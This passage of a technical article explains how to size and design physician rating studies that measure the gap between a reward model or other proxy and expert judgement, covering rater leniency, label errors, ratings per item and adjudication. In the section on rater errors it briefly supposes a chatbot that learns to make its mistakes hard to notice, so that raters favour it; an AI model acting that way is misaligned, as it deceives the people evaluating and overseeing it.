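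A company can remove the leniency term, *L*/*R*, by defining the gold label as the average verdict of its own ten physicians, because their leniency is then part of the label. The result then applies only to those ten people. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the same choice in radiology, where researchers can treat the doctors who read the scans either as a sample of all radiologists or as the only ones of interest. It recommends the second option for studies with fewer than four readers. The leniency term can also shrink without disappearing, when the panel includes a sizeable share of all qualified people. If only 40 people in the world are qualified and ten of them take part, the term falls by a quarter.

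### Comparing two checkpoints

Leniency matters less when a company wants to know whether the gap grew during training. It can ask the same physicians to rate answers from two checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different stages of training. Any steady leniency then cancels out of the change in the gap. If each checkpoint supplies a separate sample of *N* items, with the same variances, the variance of the estimated change is

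2(*I* + *W*/*K*)/*N* + *C*/*R*

where *C* measures how much physicians differ in their view of the change. It is zero if every physician is exactly as lenient towards the new checkpoint as towards the old one. In that case, the HealthBench figures give the following smallest detectable changes for panels of ten.

| Cases per checkpoint | Same panel for both checkpoints | A new panel for each checkpoint |
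|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.2 points | 11.6 points |
| 4,000 | 2.6 points | 8.6 points |

If the company keeps the same panel, it is once again worth paying for more cases. Using a new panel each time may lead the company to mistake a change of physicians for a change in the model.

Leniency cancels only if each physician rates the same share of the answers from both checkpoints. Otherwise, a lenient physician might rate most of the new checkpoint's answers. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this problem with professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. They strongly recommend giving one rater all the systems' translations of the same document. This cancels both general leniency and reactions to particular material, such as a translator's strict views on the style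 of legal texts. For a medical chatbot, the equivalent is having one physician rate both checkpoints' answers to the same patient's question.

The translators' ratings also show that people can disagree about individual items and still agree about which system is better. For English–Chinese translation, Riley and colleagues compared how pairs of translators ranked the systems. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement averaged 0.29 for a single document and 0.85 across all documents that both translators rated. For English–German, it rose from 0.40 to 0.69.

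Riley and colleagues recommend, less strongly, rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. This can help when raters have scored different mixes of systems, but it does not help estimate a single gap, because rescaling the scores of ten strict physicians to their common average still leaves the panel too strict.

The term *C*/*R* remains even in a well-balanced comparison. Training might make a chatbot's answers longer, which some physicians like and others dislike. If their views of the change have a standard deviation of 3 points, ten physicians cannot reliably detect a change smaller than 2.7 points. Hillis and Schartz describe a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan. Every radiologist read both scans of all 114 patients, so differences in general skill cancelled out, but some radiologists benefited more than others from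 one type of scan. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a radiologist would give a patient with a tear a higher rating than a patient without one. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, a new study would need 170 patients with six radiologists or 213 with five, and even 2,000 patients would not be enough with three.

Physicians may also become stricter over time. A company should keep answers from the first checkpoint and have the panel rate them again alongside the new ones, in random order and without knowing which checkpoint each answer came from. If it instead compares the new ratings with ratings from several months ago, it cannot tell a change in the physicians from a change in the chatbot.

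### Errors in yes/no labels

So far, the gold label has been the average verdict of all qualified physicians, which means one physician's unusual verdict adds noise but no bias. For questions with a correct answer, such as whether a dose matches the official guideline, the gold label is that answer, and even random mistakes cause bias.

Suppose that each rater gives the correct yes/no label with probability *q*, whatever the correct label is. If a system's answers are right a fraction *p* of the time, raters will pass a fraction

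*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*

of them. When the company subtracts one system's pass rate from another's, the 1 − *q* cancels and the true difference shrinks by a factor of 2*q* − 1. With raters who are right 90% of the time, a 10-point difference appears as 8 points. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, derive the same factor for two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, when people supply the answer key and sometimes get it wrong.

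This shrinkage applies to differences between systems, but rater errors can widen the gap between a proxy and the gold label, or create one where none exists. If a perfect proxy passes 90% of answers, raters who are right 90% of the time will pass only 82%, and the company will see a false gap of 8 points. It can correct for this if it knows the raters' error rates.

The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so errors multiply it by about 1/(2*q* − 1)². Companies rarely know *q*, but they can measure pairwise agreement, *A*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

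*A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

and therefore 2*A* − 1 = (2*q* − 1)². The number of labels needed is thus multiplied by about 1/(2*A* − 1).

| Pairwise agreement | Accuracy of each rater | Share of the difference that remains | Labels needed, compared with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 89% | 1.25 times |
| 71% | 82% | 65% | 2.4 times |
| 60% | 72% | 45% | 5 times |

Psychologists have a similar rule for test scores. Ellis (2012) explains in *A standard for test reliability in group research* that the measured difference between two groups, in standard deviations, equals the true difference multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. In one example, a study needs 42 participants if the test is perfectly reliable and 388 if its reliability is 0.10, close to the tenfold increase the rule predicts. When half of the labels are yes and half are no, Cohen's kappa equals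 2*A* − 1, so kappa takes the place of reliability.

A clinical trial provides a check on the shrinkage factor. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* reports how well a trial with 2,512 participants could compare two groups if software read the patients' records and sometimes misclassified the outcome. With perfect labels, the smallest difference the trial could detect was 5.4 percentage points. If the software correctly classified 80% of patients with the outcome and 80% of those without it, the factor would be 0.6 and the smallest detectable difference would be about 9 points. This is consistent with the paper's finding that the smallest detectable difference stayed below 10 points.

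The 1/(2*A* − 1) rule works best when about half of the answers pass, or when the same label scores both systems, as with an answer key. It underestimates the number of labels needed when raters judge each system's answers separately and nearly all the answers are good. Suppose two systems are each right about 90% of the time. Perfect labels would vary little, so rater errors would add a lot of noise as well as shrinking the difference. At 71% agreement, the company would need about 4.8 times as many labels as with perfect raters, twice what the rule predicts.

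The rule also fails if raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, give formulas for this case, in which the shrinkage factor becomes sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that raters pass, and specificity is the share of bad answers that they fail. Pairwise agreement does not determine these two rates. Suppose that 90% of a system's answers are good, and that raters pass 96% of the good answers but fail only 19% of the bad ones. Two raters will still agree 90% of the time. Under the rule, 89% of a difference between systems would remain, but only 15% actually does.

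Mistakes can also depend on the item. If an item misleads every rater into giving the same wrong answer, they agree perfectly, and the rule treats their labels as accurate. The company then overestimates accuracy and will buy too few labels.

The most serious failure occurs when raters' mistakes favour the worse system. Dorner and Hardt show that the measured difference depends on how accurate the labels are on the items that only the better system gets right and on the items that only the worse system gets right. Suppose the better system alone is right on 20% of items and the worse system alone on 10%, so the true difference is 10 points. If the labels are 70% accurate on the first group and 95% accurate on the second, the expected measured difference is 0.4 × 20 − 0.9 × 10, or −1 point. The worse system appears slightly better, and collecting more labels only makes the company more confident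 in the wrong answer. Dorner and Hardt suggest this could happen if the worse system had trained on part of the test set and learned the errors in its labels. A chatbot that has learned to make its mistakes hard to notice could have the same advantage.

Finally, the rule assumes that disagreement comes from mistakes. If two physicians disagree because one puts more weight on a clear warning and the other on a short answer, neither is necessarily wrong, and their agreement rate can't be used to estimate *q*.

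### The limit for a perfect proxy

The proxy being tested can also make a spot check more precise. A company usually has proxy scores for far more outputs than physicians can rate. If the sampled answers have unusually high proxy scores, their physician ratings are probably unusually high too, and the company can adjust for that. Methods for combining many proxy scores with a few physician ratings include control variates and prediction-powered inference.

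Rater disagreement limits how much these methods can save. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, calculated the limit for control variates. Suppose that a company collects *n* independent ratings, each on a different item. Let *G* be the variance of the gold labels, *V* the variance of ratings around an item's gold label, and ρ the correlation between the proxy and the gold label. The variance of the estimated average gold label is

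- (*G* + *V*)/*n* from the ratings alone
- (*G*(1 − ρ²) + *V*)/*n* when the company also uses the proxy

Even if the proxy is perfectly correlated with the gold label, a variance of *V*/*n* remains. Such a proxy shows exactly how much better one answer is than another, but all its scores could still be 7 points too high. To find out, the company has to compare them with human ratings, which are as noisy as before. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method using the same ratings and proxy scores can guarantee a lower variance.

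A proxy can reduce the number of ratings needed by at most a factor of 1 + *G*/*V*, which it achieves when it is perfectly correlated. Chaganty and colleagues measured the ratio *V*/*G* by having crowdworkers rate summaries of news articles and answers to questions.

| What the crowdworkers judged | *V*/*G* | Largest possible reduction in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 1.8 times |
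| Overall quality of a summary | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| Whether any source paragraph supports an answer | 0.95 | 2.1 times |
| Average support for an answer across paragraphs | 0.91 | 2.1 times |
| Lack of repetition in a summary | 0.61 | 2.6 times |
| How much editing a summary needs | 0.36 | 3.8 times |

The actual savings were much smaller, between 7% and 13%, because the automatic scores available in 2018 correlated only weakly with human judgement. Current proxies may do better, but they can't exceed the limits in the table on the same tasks. Chaganty and colleagues also simulated a perfect proxy and reported reductions of 2.4 to 7.3 times, some of them well above those limits. Their simulated proxy was the average of the two or three ratings for each item, so it shared some of their errors. The limits from the formula are therefore more reliable.

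HealthBench has a higher ratio, about 1.7, so a perfectly correlated proxy could reduce the number of ratings needed by a factor of at most 1.6. This assumes that every rating comes from a different physician. With 400 cases and only ten physicians, a perfectly correlated proxy would lower the smallest detectable gap from 8.2 points to 7.4, because it does not reduce the leniency term. Dividing the same 400 ratings among 40 physicians would lower the gap to 6.5 without the proxy and to 5.4 with it.

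## Dividing the budget between items and raters

A company with money for 400 ratings can have physicians rate 400 answers once, 200 answers twice or 40 answers ten times. One rating per item is usually better value for estimating an average gap, unless items cost a lot to prepare. Benchmark builders often collect three to five ratings per item instead and keep the majority label.

### One rating per item

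The variance of an estimated gap is *I*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*) + *L*/*R*. If the company can afford a fixed number of ratings, *NK*, the within-item term, *W*/(*NK*), is the same however it divides them. The leniency term, *L*/*R*, depends only on the number of physicians. Only *I*/*N* changes with the division, and it is smallest when every rating goes to a different item. In the medical example, 20 physicians sharing 400 ratings could detect the following gaps.

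| Ratings per answer | Answers | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.7 points |
| 2 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 40 | 7.9 points |

Rating a new answer averages out physicians' reactions and inconsistency just as well as rating the same answer again, and it also shows how the proxy performs on one more answer. In *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, A’Hern (2021) calculated that when 35% of the variance in a clinical study comes from real differences between patients, measuring every patient twice is worth as much as recruiting 48% more patients. In the medical example, item variance makes up 36% of the combined item and within-item variance, so a second rating of every answer is worth as much as 47% more answers, while the same money would buy 100% more answers.

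A single rating measures an answer poorly. When ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 20 points, one physician's rating is not enough to show that the reward model scored that answer 15 points too high. A company that wants to know which answers the reward model scores wrongly, and not just its average error, needs several ratings of each answer.

### When items are expensive to prepare

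Chatbot answers cost almost nothing to produce, but other items can cost more than the ratings, because an expert may have to write a realistic case or remove personal details from a patient's record. Let *b* be the cost of preparing an item and *c* the cost of one rating, including the time the rater spends reading the item, since every additional rater has to read it.

A budget *B* then pays for *B*/(*b* + *cK*) items. Leaving out leniency, the variance of the estimated gap is

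(*I* + *W*/*K*)(*b* + *cK*)/*B* = (*Ib* + *Wc* + *IcK* + *Wb*/*K*)/*B*

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on *K*. One rises with *K* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*K* = √[(*b*/*c*) × (*W*/*I*)]

Ellis derives the same formula for psychological tests, in which the repeated measurements can be test questions, raters or retests.

In the HealthBench figures, the within-item variance is 0.108 and the item variance is 0.065, a ratio of 1.66. If preparing a case costs four times as much as a rating, the optimal number of ratings per case is √(4 × 1.66), or about 2.6. Suppose the company has 40 physicians and a budget equal to the cost of 2,000 ratings.

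| Ratings per case | Cases | Total ratings | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 6.5 points |
| 2 | 333 | 667 | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 286 | 857 | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 222 | 1,111 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 143 | 1,429 | 7.1 points |

The choice between two, three and five ratings per case hardly matters, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough. Going from *K* to *K* + 1 ratings is worthwhile if (*b*/*c*) × (*W*/*I*) is greater than *K*(*K* + 1). On these figures, a second rating is worthwhile if preparing a case costs more than 1.2 times as much as rating it once.

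Ellis also offers a way to check an existing design. The reliability of the averaged measurement should equal 1 minus the measurements' share of the total cost, so if ratings account for 17% of the cost, the reliability should be 0.83. This means that the share of the cost spent on ratings should match the share of the variance due to rating noise. With three ratings per HealthBench case, ratings account for 43% of the cost and rating noise for 36% of the variance, so spending on ratings is slightly too high. With two, the shares are 33% and 45%, so spending is slightly too low.

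A better proxy increases the optimal number of ratings per answer, because if the proxy makes nearly the same error on every answer, fewer answers are enough to reveal it. If the item variance in the medical example fell from 225 to 25 and the cost ratio were 4, the optimum would rise from 2.7 ratings per answer to 8. If items were free, one rating per answer would still be best.

*Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* reaches similar conclusions for studies that measure people's exposure one or more times. It generally recommends measuring as many people as possible once each, even when exposure varies about as much within a person as between people. Repeat measurements are worthwhile when recruitment is expensive and people differ little from one another. The best design then depends heavily on costs that do not rise in proportion to the work, such as a minimum fee for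 each expert.

Sometimes a company cannot get more items. If only 60 suitable cases are available in the medical example, the smallest gap that 20 physicians can detect is 9.6 points with one rating per case and 7.0 points with five. More ratings from the same physicians could not bring it below 6.3 points.

### Choosing the better of two systems

Dorner and Hardt proved that single labels are also best for choosing between two systems, under fairly general conditions. They consider two classifiers, one more accurate than the other, and a fixed budget of yes/no labels. The budget can cover many items with one label each, or fewer items with an odd number of labels each, where the majority vote becomes the final label. The classifier that matches more of the final labels wins. If the budget is large enough, the more accurate classifier is most likely to win when each item has one label.

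The case of three raters shows why. If each rater is right with probability *q*, a majority of three is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The majority vote reverses some of the shrinkage that rater errors cause, and makes the measured difference between the systems larger by a factor of

1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 1.32 for raters who are right 80% of the time and can never exceed 1.5. But three labels per item leave only a third as many items, which increases the noise by a factor of about √3, or 1.73. The majority vote costs more in noise than it gains in accuracy.

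This comparison is only a rough guide. Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, a result about the probability of rare events, to calculate how quickly the chance of picking the worse classifier falls as the budget grows. The proof applies only to large budgets. For small ones, they calculated exact probabilities across more than four billion combinations of settings, and single labels were consistently best.

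By the rough comparison, single labels would still do better than a more flexible scheme that collects two labels and buys a third only when the first two disagree. Raters who are close to guessing disagree about half the time, so this scheme uses about 2.5 labels per item on average. On a fixed budget, it increases the measured difference by a factor of 1.5 at most, while the noise rises by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.58.

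The theorem assumes that raters make independent errors and are right more than half the time on every item. Some items can be harder than others, but this usually makes majority votes less useful. If all raters are right on some items and all wrong on the rest, extra labels on the same item do not help. The theorem can fail if rater errors favour the worse system, or if difficulty varies much more among the items that only the worse system gets right. In the earlier example where single labels put the worse system 1 point ahead, majority votes of three would put the better system 1.5 points ahead.

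Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for expensive items and for cases where measuring one system's accuracy matters more than ranking several. The latter exception applies to a proxy–gold gap when the gold label is the correct answer to a factual question, because raters' random mistakes then bias the measured gap. In the earlier example of a perfect proxy that appears 8 points too generous, labelling more items once each would not reduce the false gap, but taking the majority of three labels per item would reduce it to 2.2 points. The company therefore needs either several labels per item or a correction for the raters' error rate.

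### Experiments with professional translators

Riley and colleagues used real ratings to test several ways of assigning work to raters. For each of 181 documents, three translators had rated every system's translation. Seven translators worked on English–German and six on English–Chinese. The researchers simulated smaller studies by keeping only some of these ratings, then checked how often another simulated study replicated the first one's findings. A pair counted as a success only if every significant difference between systems in the first study had the same direction in the second.

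Rating each translation once was consistently more reliable than rating half as many documents twice. This held for both language pairs.

The way translations were assigned to translators made a large difference. When one translator rated all the systems' translations of a document, the success rate for English–German was roughly double that of unrestricted assignment. Another design gave each translator the same number of outputs from every system, but the outputs could come from different documents. This cancels differences in translators' general leniency but not their reactions to a particular text. It worked much better than unrestricted assignment, though usually not as well as keeping each document with one translator.

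The evidence is mixed on whether raters should share the work equally. For English–German, results were more repeatable when translators did equal shares, but for English–Chinese they were more repeatable when a few translators did most of the work. Riley and colleagues attribute the English–Chinese result to the translators' strong agreement on the overall ranking, despite their disagreement on individual documents. The ranking therefore came out much the same whichever translators did most of the work.

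The way they simulated studies may also have contributed. The English–Chinese documents formed two groups, each with its own three translators. If one translator does all the work in each group, only nine combinations are possible, so one in nine pairs of simulated studies would use exactly the same people. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, together with clear guidelines and training. The case for equal workloads is stronger when measuring an average gap, because unequal workloads increase the leniency term.

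The results only weakly support rescaling each rater's scores. Rescaling improved repeatability, but only slightly in large English–German studies that already used the recommended assignment. It helped much more when workloads were very uneven or when different translators had rated different systems' outputs. Rescaling is therefore mainly a way to compensate for poor study design. It also removes the original units, so a company can no longer subtract the ratings from proxy scores on a 0–100 scale.

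The raters were experienced translators, and the study measured only how repeatable a ranking was. A repeatable ranking can still be wrong if the translators share a preference.

### Simulations that favour more raters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology often recommend far more ratings per item in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They fitted statistical models to existing human ratings and used those models to generate new ratings. They compared two simulated AI models. The better one drew its labels from the same distribution as the human raters, and the worse one drew from a mixture that was 30% noise. They looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to detect the difference, trying between 1 and 500 ratings per item.

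They used several measures of how close a model was to the humans. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model and the humans have the same most common label. Total variation compares the full distributions of labels, so it distinguishes an item that 60% of people call offensive from one that 90% call offensive.

| What people rated | Accuracy: total ratings needed | Accuracy: best number per item | Total variation: total ratings needed | Total variation: best number per item |
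|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Point of view of tweets about jobs | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job changes mentioned in tweets | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When the metric was accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five cases. More ratings can even hide the difference between a slightly noisy model and a better one, because pooling enough of the noisy model's responses still gives the right majority label. When the metric was total variation, many ratings per item always worked better, since a single rating can only suggest that 0% or 100% of people hold a view.

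Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion, which often takes more than ten raters per item. Estimating the average gap between proxy and expert scores also calls for more items, because it doesn't require measuring the range of opinion. To test whether its proxy can predict how much physicians will disagree, a company needs many ratings per answer.

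Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied numerical ratings and found that even five to ten per item were too few for many common measures. These included mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between a model's score and the human average. With 1,000 items, telling two similar models apart by mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item.

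This happens because the metric uses absolute differences. In the medical example, suppose the reward model matched every gold label exactly. With one rating per answer, the average difference would be close to zero, because ratings that are too high cancel ratings that are too low. But the average absolute difference would be about 16 points, all of it from disagreement among physicians. It would fall to 8 points with 4 ratings per answer and to 3.2 with 25, but adding answers would not reduce it. Homan and colleagues found that more items helped more than extra ratings when they instead counted how often one model was closer to the humans than the other. This is because small errors in the human average rarely change which model is closer.

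Even measures of the full range of opinion can need very different numbers of raters. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) studies models that learn from the share of raters who choose each label. Three raters per item gave 81% of the benefit of 100 raters for predicting those shares, but only 51% for predicting which items raters would disagree about most. With 20 raters per item, the figures were 94% and 89%.

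AI judges are a cheap source of extra ratings but a poor substitute for more people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 language models with large groups of people on three tasks about how sentences relate to each other. The models' combined labels matched the distribution of human opinion about as well as the labels of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. The paper estimates that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four people, because the models make many of the same errors.

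The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also differ from a spot check in ways that favour more ratings per item. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per comment covers only about eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per tweet cover just one. So few items can be enough in a simulation that mixes the same proportion of noise into every item. But a real reward model may score answers about colds accurately and answers about drug doses far too high, and a sample of eight answers could easily miss the drug-dose errors.

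The simulated models also produced as many responses per item as the humans did, and these responses did not count against the budget. Collecting more ratings per item therefore gave more precise estimates for both the models and the people. A reward model gives each answer one fixed score, so in a spot check more ratings improve only the estimate of human judgement.

Even for total variation, many ratings per item did not always help much. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings of comments, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rating per comment, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. For accuracy, the corresponding figures were 86%, 56% and 23%. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on new ratings, because collecting them would have been too expensive.

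### Following raters across items

Both sets of simulations treated every rating as independent, as if nobody rated more than one item. Pandita and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2026 study of annotator modelling. They used 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. In one version of the simulation, they drew new raters for each conversation, and in the other they used the same group of raters for every conversation.

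With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 with new raters for each conversation and 0.045 with the same group throughout. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two models were equally good, so the evidence was weaker when the simulation included each person's habits. The two designs differed more when the worse model had 20% of its labels randomly changed instead of 30%. In that case, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference with new raters for each conversation, but even 50,000 were too few with the same group.

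For comments that people had rated in batches, keeping each batch with its raters increased the required budget up to fivefold. With mean absolute error as the metric, it also raised the best number of ratings per comment from 9 to 20. With accuracy as the metric, one rating per comment was still best.

On the chatbot conversations, the best number of ratings per conversation for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 when the same group rated everything. In that version, however, each added rating per conversation also meant one more rater overall, which helped average out differences in leniency. A company can also average these out by giving different items to different people. In the medical example, the smallest detectable gap is 8.6 points if four physicians all rate the same 100 answers. With the same 400 ratings, it falls to 4.1 points if 40 physicians each rate ten different answers.

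The best number of ratings for accuracy is less certain. On the chatbot conversations, it was 40 in both versions of this simulation, but *Forest vs Tree* found that one rating was best for the same dataset. The result evidently depends on how researchers simulate the ratings, so companies should not treat either number as a general rule.

### A practical design

Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels on a small set of items, to find ambiguities and improve the instructions. The pilot serves this purpose. For the main check, the company has to decide how many physicians to recruit. If recruiting and training a physician costs *a*, the best number of ratings per physician, with one rating per item and free items, is

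√[(*a*/*c*) × (*I* + *W*)/*L*]

This comes from the same kind of calculation as the formula for ratings per item. In the medical example, (*I* + *W*)/*L* is 625/25, or 25. If training a physician costs as much as four ratings, each physician should rate √(4 × 25) = 10 answers. A budget equal to the cost of 560 ratings then allows the following choices.

| Physicians | Answers per physician | Total answers | Smallest detectable gap |
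|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 520 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 24 | 480 | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 4.1 points |
| 80 | 3 | 240 | 4.8 points |

The pilot's estimate of leniency is imprecise, so the company should lean towards more physicians. If the standard deviation of leniency were 10 points instead of 5, the best number of answers per physician would fall to five.

With 40 physicians, the company can have 320 answers rated by one physician each and 40 rated by two. Each physician rates eight answers that nobody else sees and two that a colleague also rates. This raises the smallest detectable gap only from 4.1 points, the figure if every answer is rated once, to 4.2. The company should choose the 40 answers at random, because picking ones that look difficult would exaggerate the disagreement. It should also vary which physicians are paired, and average the two ratings of an answer before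 calculating the gap so that the answer does not count twice.

Paired ratings, unlike single ratings, make it possible to estimate how much of the noise comes from physicians and how much from the proxy. Half the average squared difference between paired ratings estimates the sum of the within-item variance and the leniency variance, which should be about 425 here. If the estimate is much higher, physicians may find the current model's answers harder to judge than those in the pilot. Forty pairs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 26 points for the standard deviation, so the company should combine it with the pilot's estimate unless the two clearly differ.

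In a comparison of two checkpoints, the same physician rates both answers to a question, so ten ratings cover five questions. The company can then calculate the change in the gap for each physician and see whether the physicians agree on its direction.

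## Reducing disagreement by clearer tasks and adjudication

A company can try to make its physicians disagree less instead of buying more ratings. It can ask them a clearer question, or have them settle their disagreements before it calculates the gap. In the medical example, a study in which 20 physicians share 400 answers can detect a gap as small as 4.7 points. If a clearer question halved the within-item variance, the study could detect a gap of 4.3 points. If it also halved the standard deviation of leniency, from 5 points to 2.5, the study could detect a gap of 3.3 points.

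Clearer tasks and adjudication can both change what the company is measuring. Physicians who follow a narrow instruction, or who give in to a persuasive colleague, may agree closely on something other than the gold label.

### Asking a clearer question

Experts sometimes disagree only because they have understood the task differently. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. One task was to look for deposits near the centre of the retina, a sign of swelling. Some specialists counted deposits up to two disc diameters away (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but the protocol allowed only one. The specialists resolved the difference in discussion, but the researchers had to exclude the specialists' independent grades for swelling from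 the analysis. A practice round would probably have exposed the problem earlier.

Raters also disagree when they lack information. Borgohain and Mariathas compared HealthBench cases using labels that physicians had assigned to the patients' messages in a separate exercise. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the message was ambiguous or left out something the answer depended on. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and on 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. If supplying the missing information lowered disagreement on the unclear messages to the level of the rest, the overall rate would fall from 19% to 13%. Nobody has tested whether it would, and the unclear messages may differ from the rest in other ways.

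A company can tell the physicians what a good answer to an unclear message has to do, such as ask for a child's age before giving a dose. It should not simply remove unclear messages from its sample, because patients will keep sending them.

With pass/fail labels, closer agreement among physicians makes the estimated gap more precise when the company compares each verdict with the proxy's verdict on the same answer, because the noise then depends on how often the two differ. Suppose the gap is 5 points and each of 400 answers has one verdict. Ignoring leniency, the smallest detectable gap is 7.0 points if proxy and physician differ on 25% of answers and 5.4 points if they differ on 15%. Closer agreement does not by itself make an average pass rate more precise. On the HealthBench figures, the variance of a single verdict is 0.177 however much physicians agree, and when they agree more, the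 cases differ more from one another.

Small details of the rating form can matter too. Chaganty and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of summaries varied more on a five-level scale than on a three-level one. When judging answers to questions, some workers approved a paragraph because it answered the question, even though it did not support the system's answer. Asking them to confirm their reasoning in a final step solved this. Making them highlight the supporting text also improved their work at no extra cost. Highlighting did not help with language errors in summaries, because workers could not reliably locate them.

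### Rubrics and practice items

A rubric is a written set of criteria or a description of what each grade means. The evidence that rubrics help experts agree is weaker than the popularity of rubrics suggests. In HealthBench, where physicians apply one criterion at a time, Borgohain and Mariathas found more disputes over criteria that called for a value judgement. But the type of criterion, its length and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the variation in disputes. Every physician in the dataset used a criterion, so we cannot tell from the data how much they would have disagreed without one.

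More detailed rubrics are not always better, at least for AI graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing language models to grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. A single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. People may respond differently, so a company should try both the single and the split rubric in its pilot. If two groups of five physicians rated the same 40 answers, each group using one version, the pilot would reliably detect a difference in within-item variance of more than about a third.

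Practice items let raters find their misunderstandings before their ratings count. Chaganty and colleagues required each worker to complete a tutorial of about ten questions, which took five or six minutes and earned a bonus of $0.75. Feedback seems to work better when it includes reasons. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists learned which of their labels were wrong, and some also saw how experts had argued about those cases. Seeing the discussions significantly improved their understanding of the correct diagnosis.

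Practice can also hide a bias. If one strict physician writes the answer key, all the raters may learn to be equally strict. The pilot would then show little variation in leniency, even though the whole panel had become stricter than the average physician. Several physicians should write the key, and the practice items should not appear in the spot check.

### Side-by-side comparisons and edit counts

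A company can show physicians two answers to the same question and ask which is better, instead of asking for a score. Leniency then largely cancels out, as it does when the same panel scores both checkpoints. The resulting win rate can show whether the proxy exaggerates the benefit of training. For example, if the reward model prefers the new checkpoint's answer in 70% of pairs and physicians prefer it in 55%, the proxy–gold gap in win rates is 15 percentage points. The win rate can't show that a reward model has scored every answer 7 points too high from the start.

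A win rate also ignores how much better the winner is. A chatbot wins 90% of comparisons if it slightly improves nine answers out of ten, even if it makes the tenth dangerous. Dev and colleagues note that pairwise grading is of limited use when a task needs a finer scale or when there is no second response to compare.

Another option is to count the edits an output needs. Chaganty and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate news summaries for overall quality and to correct their language. Relative to the real differences in quality between summaries, the variance between workers was 1.00 for the ratings and 0.36 for the edit counts. But editing raised the cost per summary from about $0.15 to about $0.40.

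At those prices, estimating average quality costs more with edit counts than with ratings. If the variance in true quality is set to 1, the total variance is 1 + 1.00 for one rating and 1 + 0.36 for one edited summary. To match the precision of 100 ratings, which cost $15, a company would need 68 edited summaries, which cost $27. At these prices, edits break even only if a near-perfect proxy removes the variation between summaries, since 36 edited summaries, costing $14.40, then match the precision of 100 ratings. Edits are also worthwhile if each item costs more than about $0.38 to prepare, because they require fewer items.

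This comparison may be slightly unfair to editing. Chaganty and colleagues found that workers who had to make edits also gave more consistent ratings, so ratings collected without edits might be noisier than those in the study. But with free items, editing would be cheaper only if the variance between workers were more than 2.6 times the variance in true quality.

Edit counts also measure something different, and Chaganty and colleagues warn that changing the question changes what is being estimated. Adding "Call an ambulance now" to a medical answer takes four words but could save a life, while tidying a long, harmless paragraph could take fifty. A company that counts edits would have to weight them by importance, and physicians may disagree about the weights.

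### Majority votes and third experts

Adjudication settles an item after raters disagree. The simplest form is a majority vote of independent raters. Alternatively, two raters judge each item and a third expert decides only the cases they dispute.

The table extends the earlier example, in which a perfect proxy passes 90% of answers and raters create a false gap of 8 points by misjudging 10% of the answers at random.

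| Procedure | Average ratings per item | Wrong labels | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 10% | 8.0 points |
| Majority of three | 3 | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| Two raters, with an equally skilled third for disputes | 2.18 | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| Two raters, with an infallible third for disputes | 2.18 | 1% | 0.8 points |

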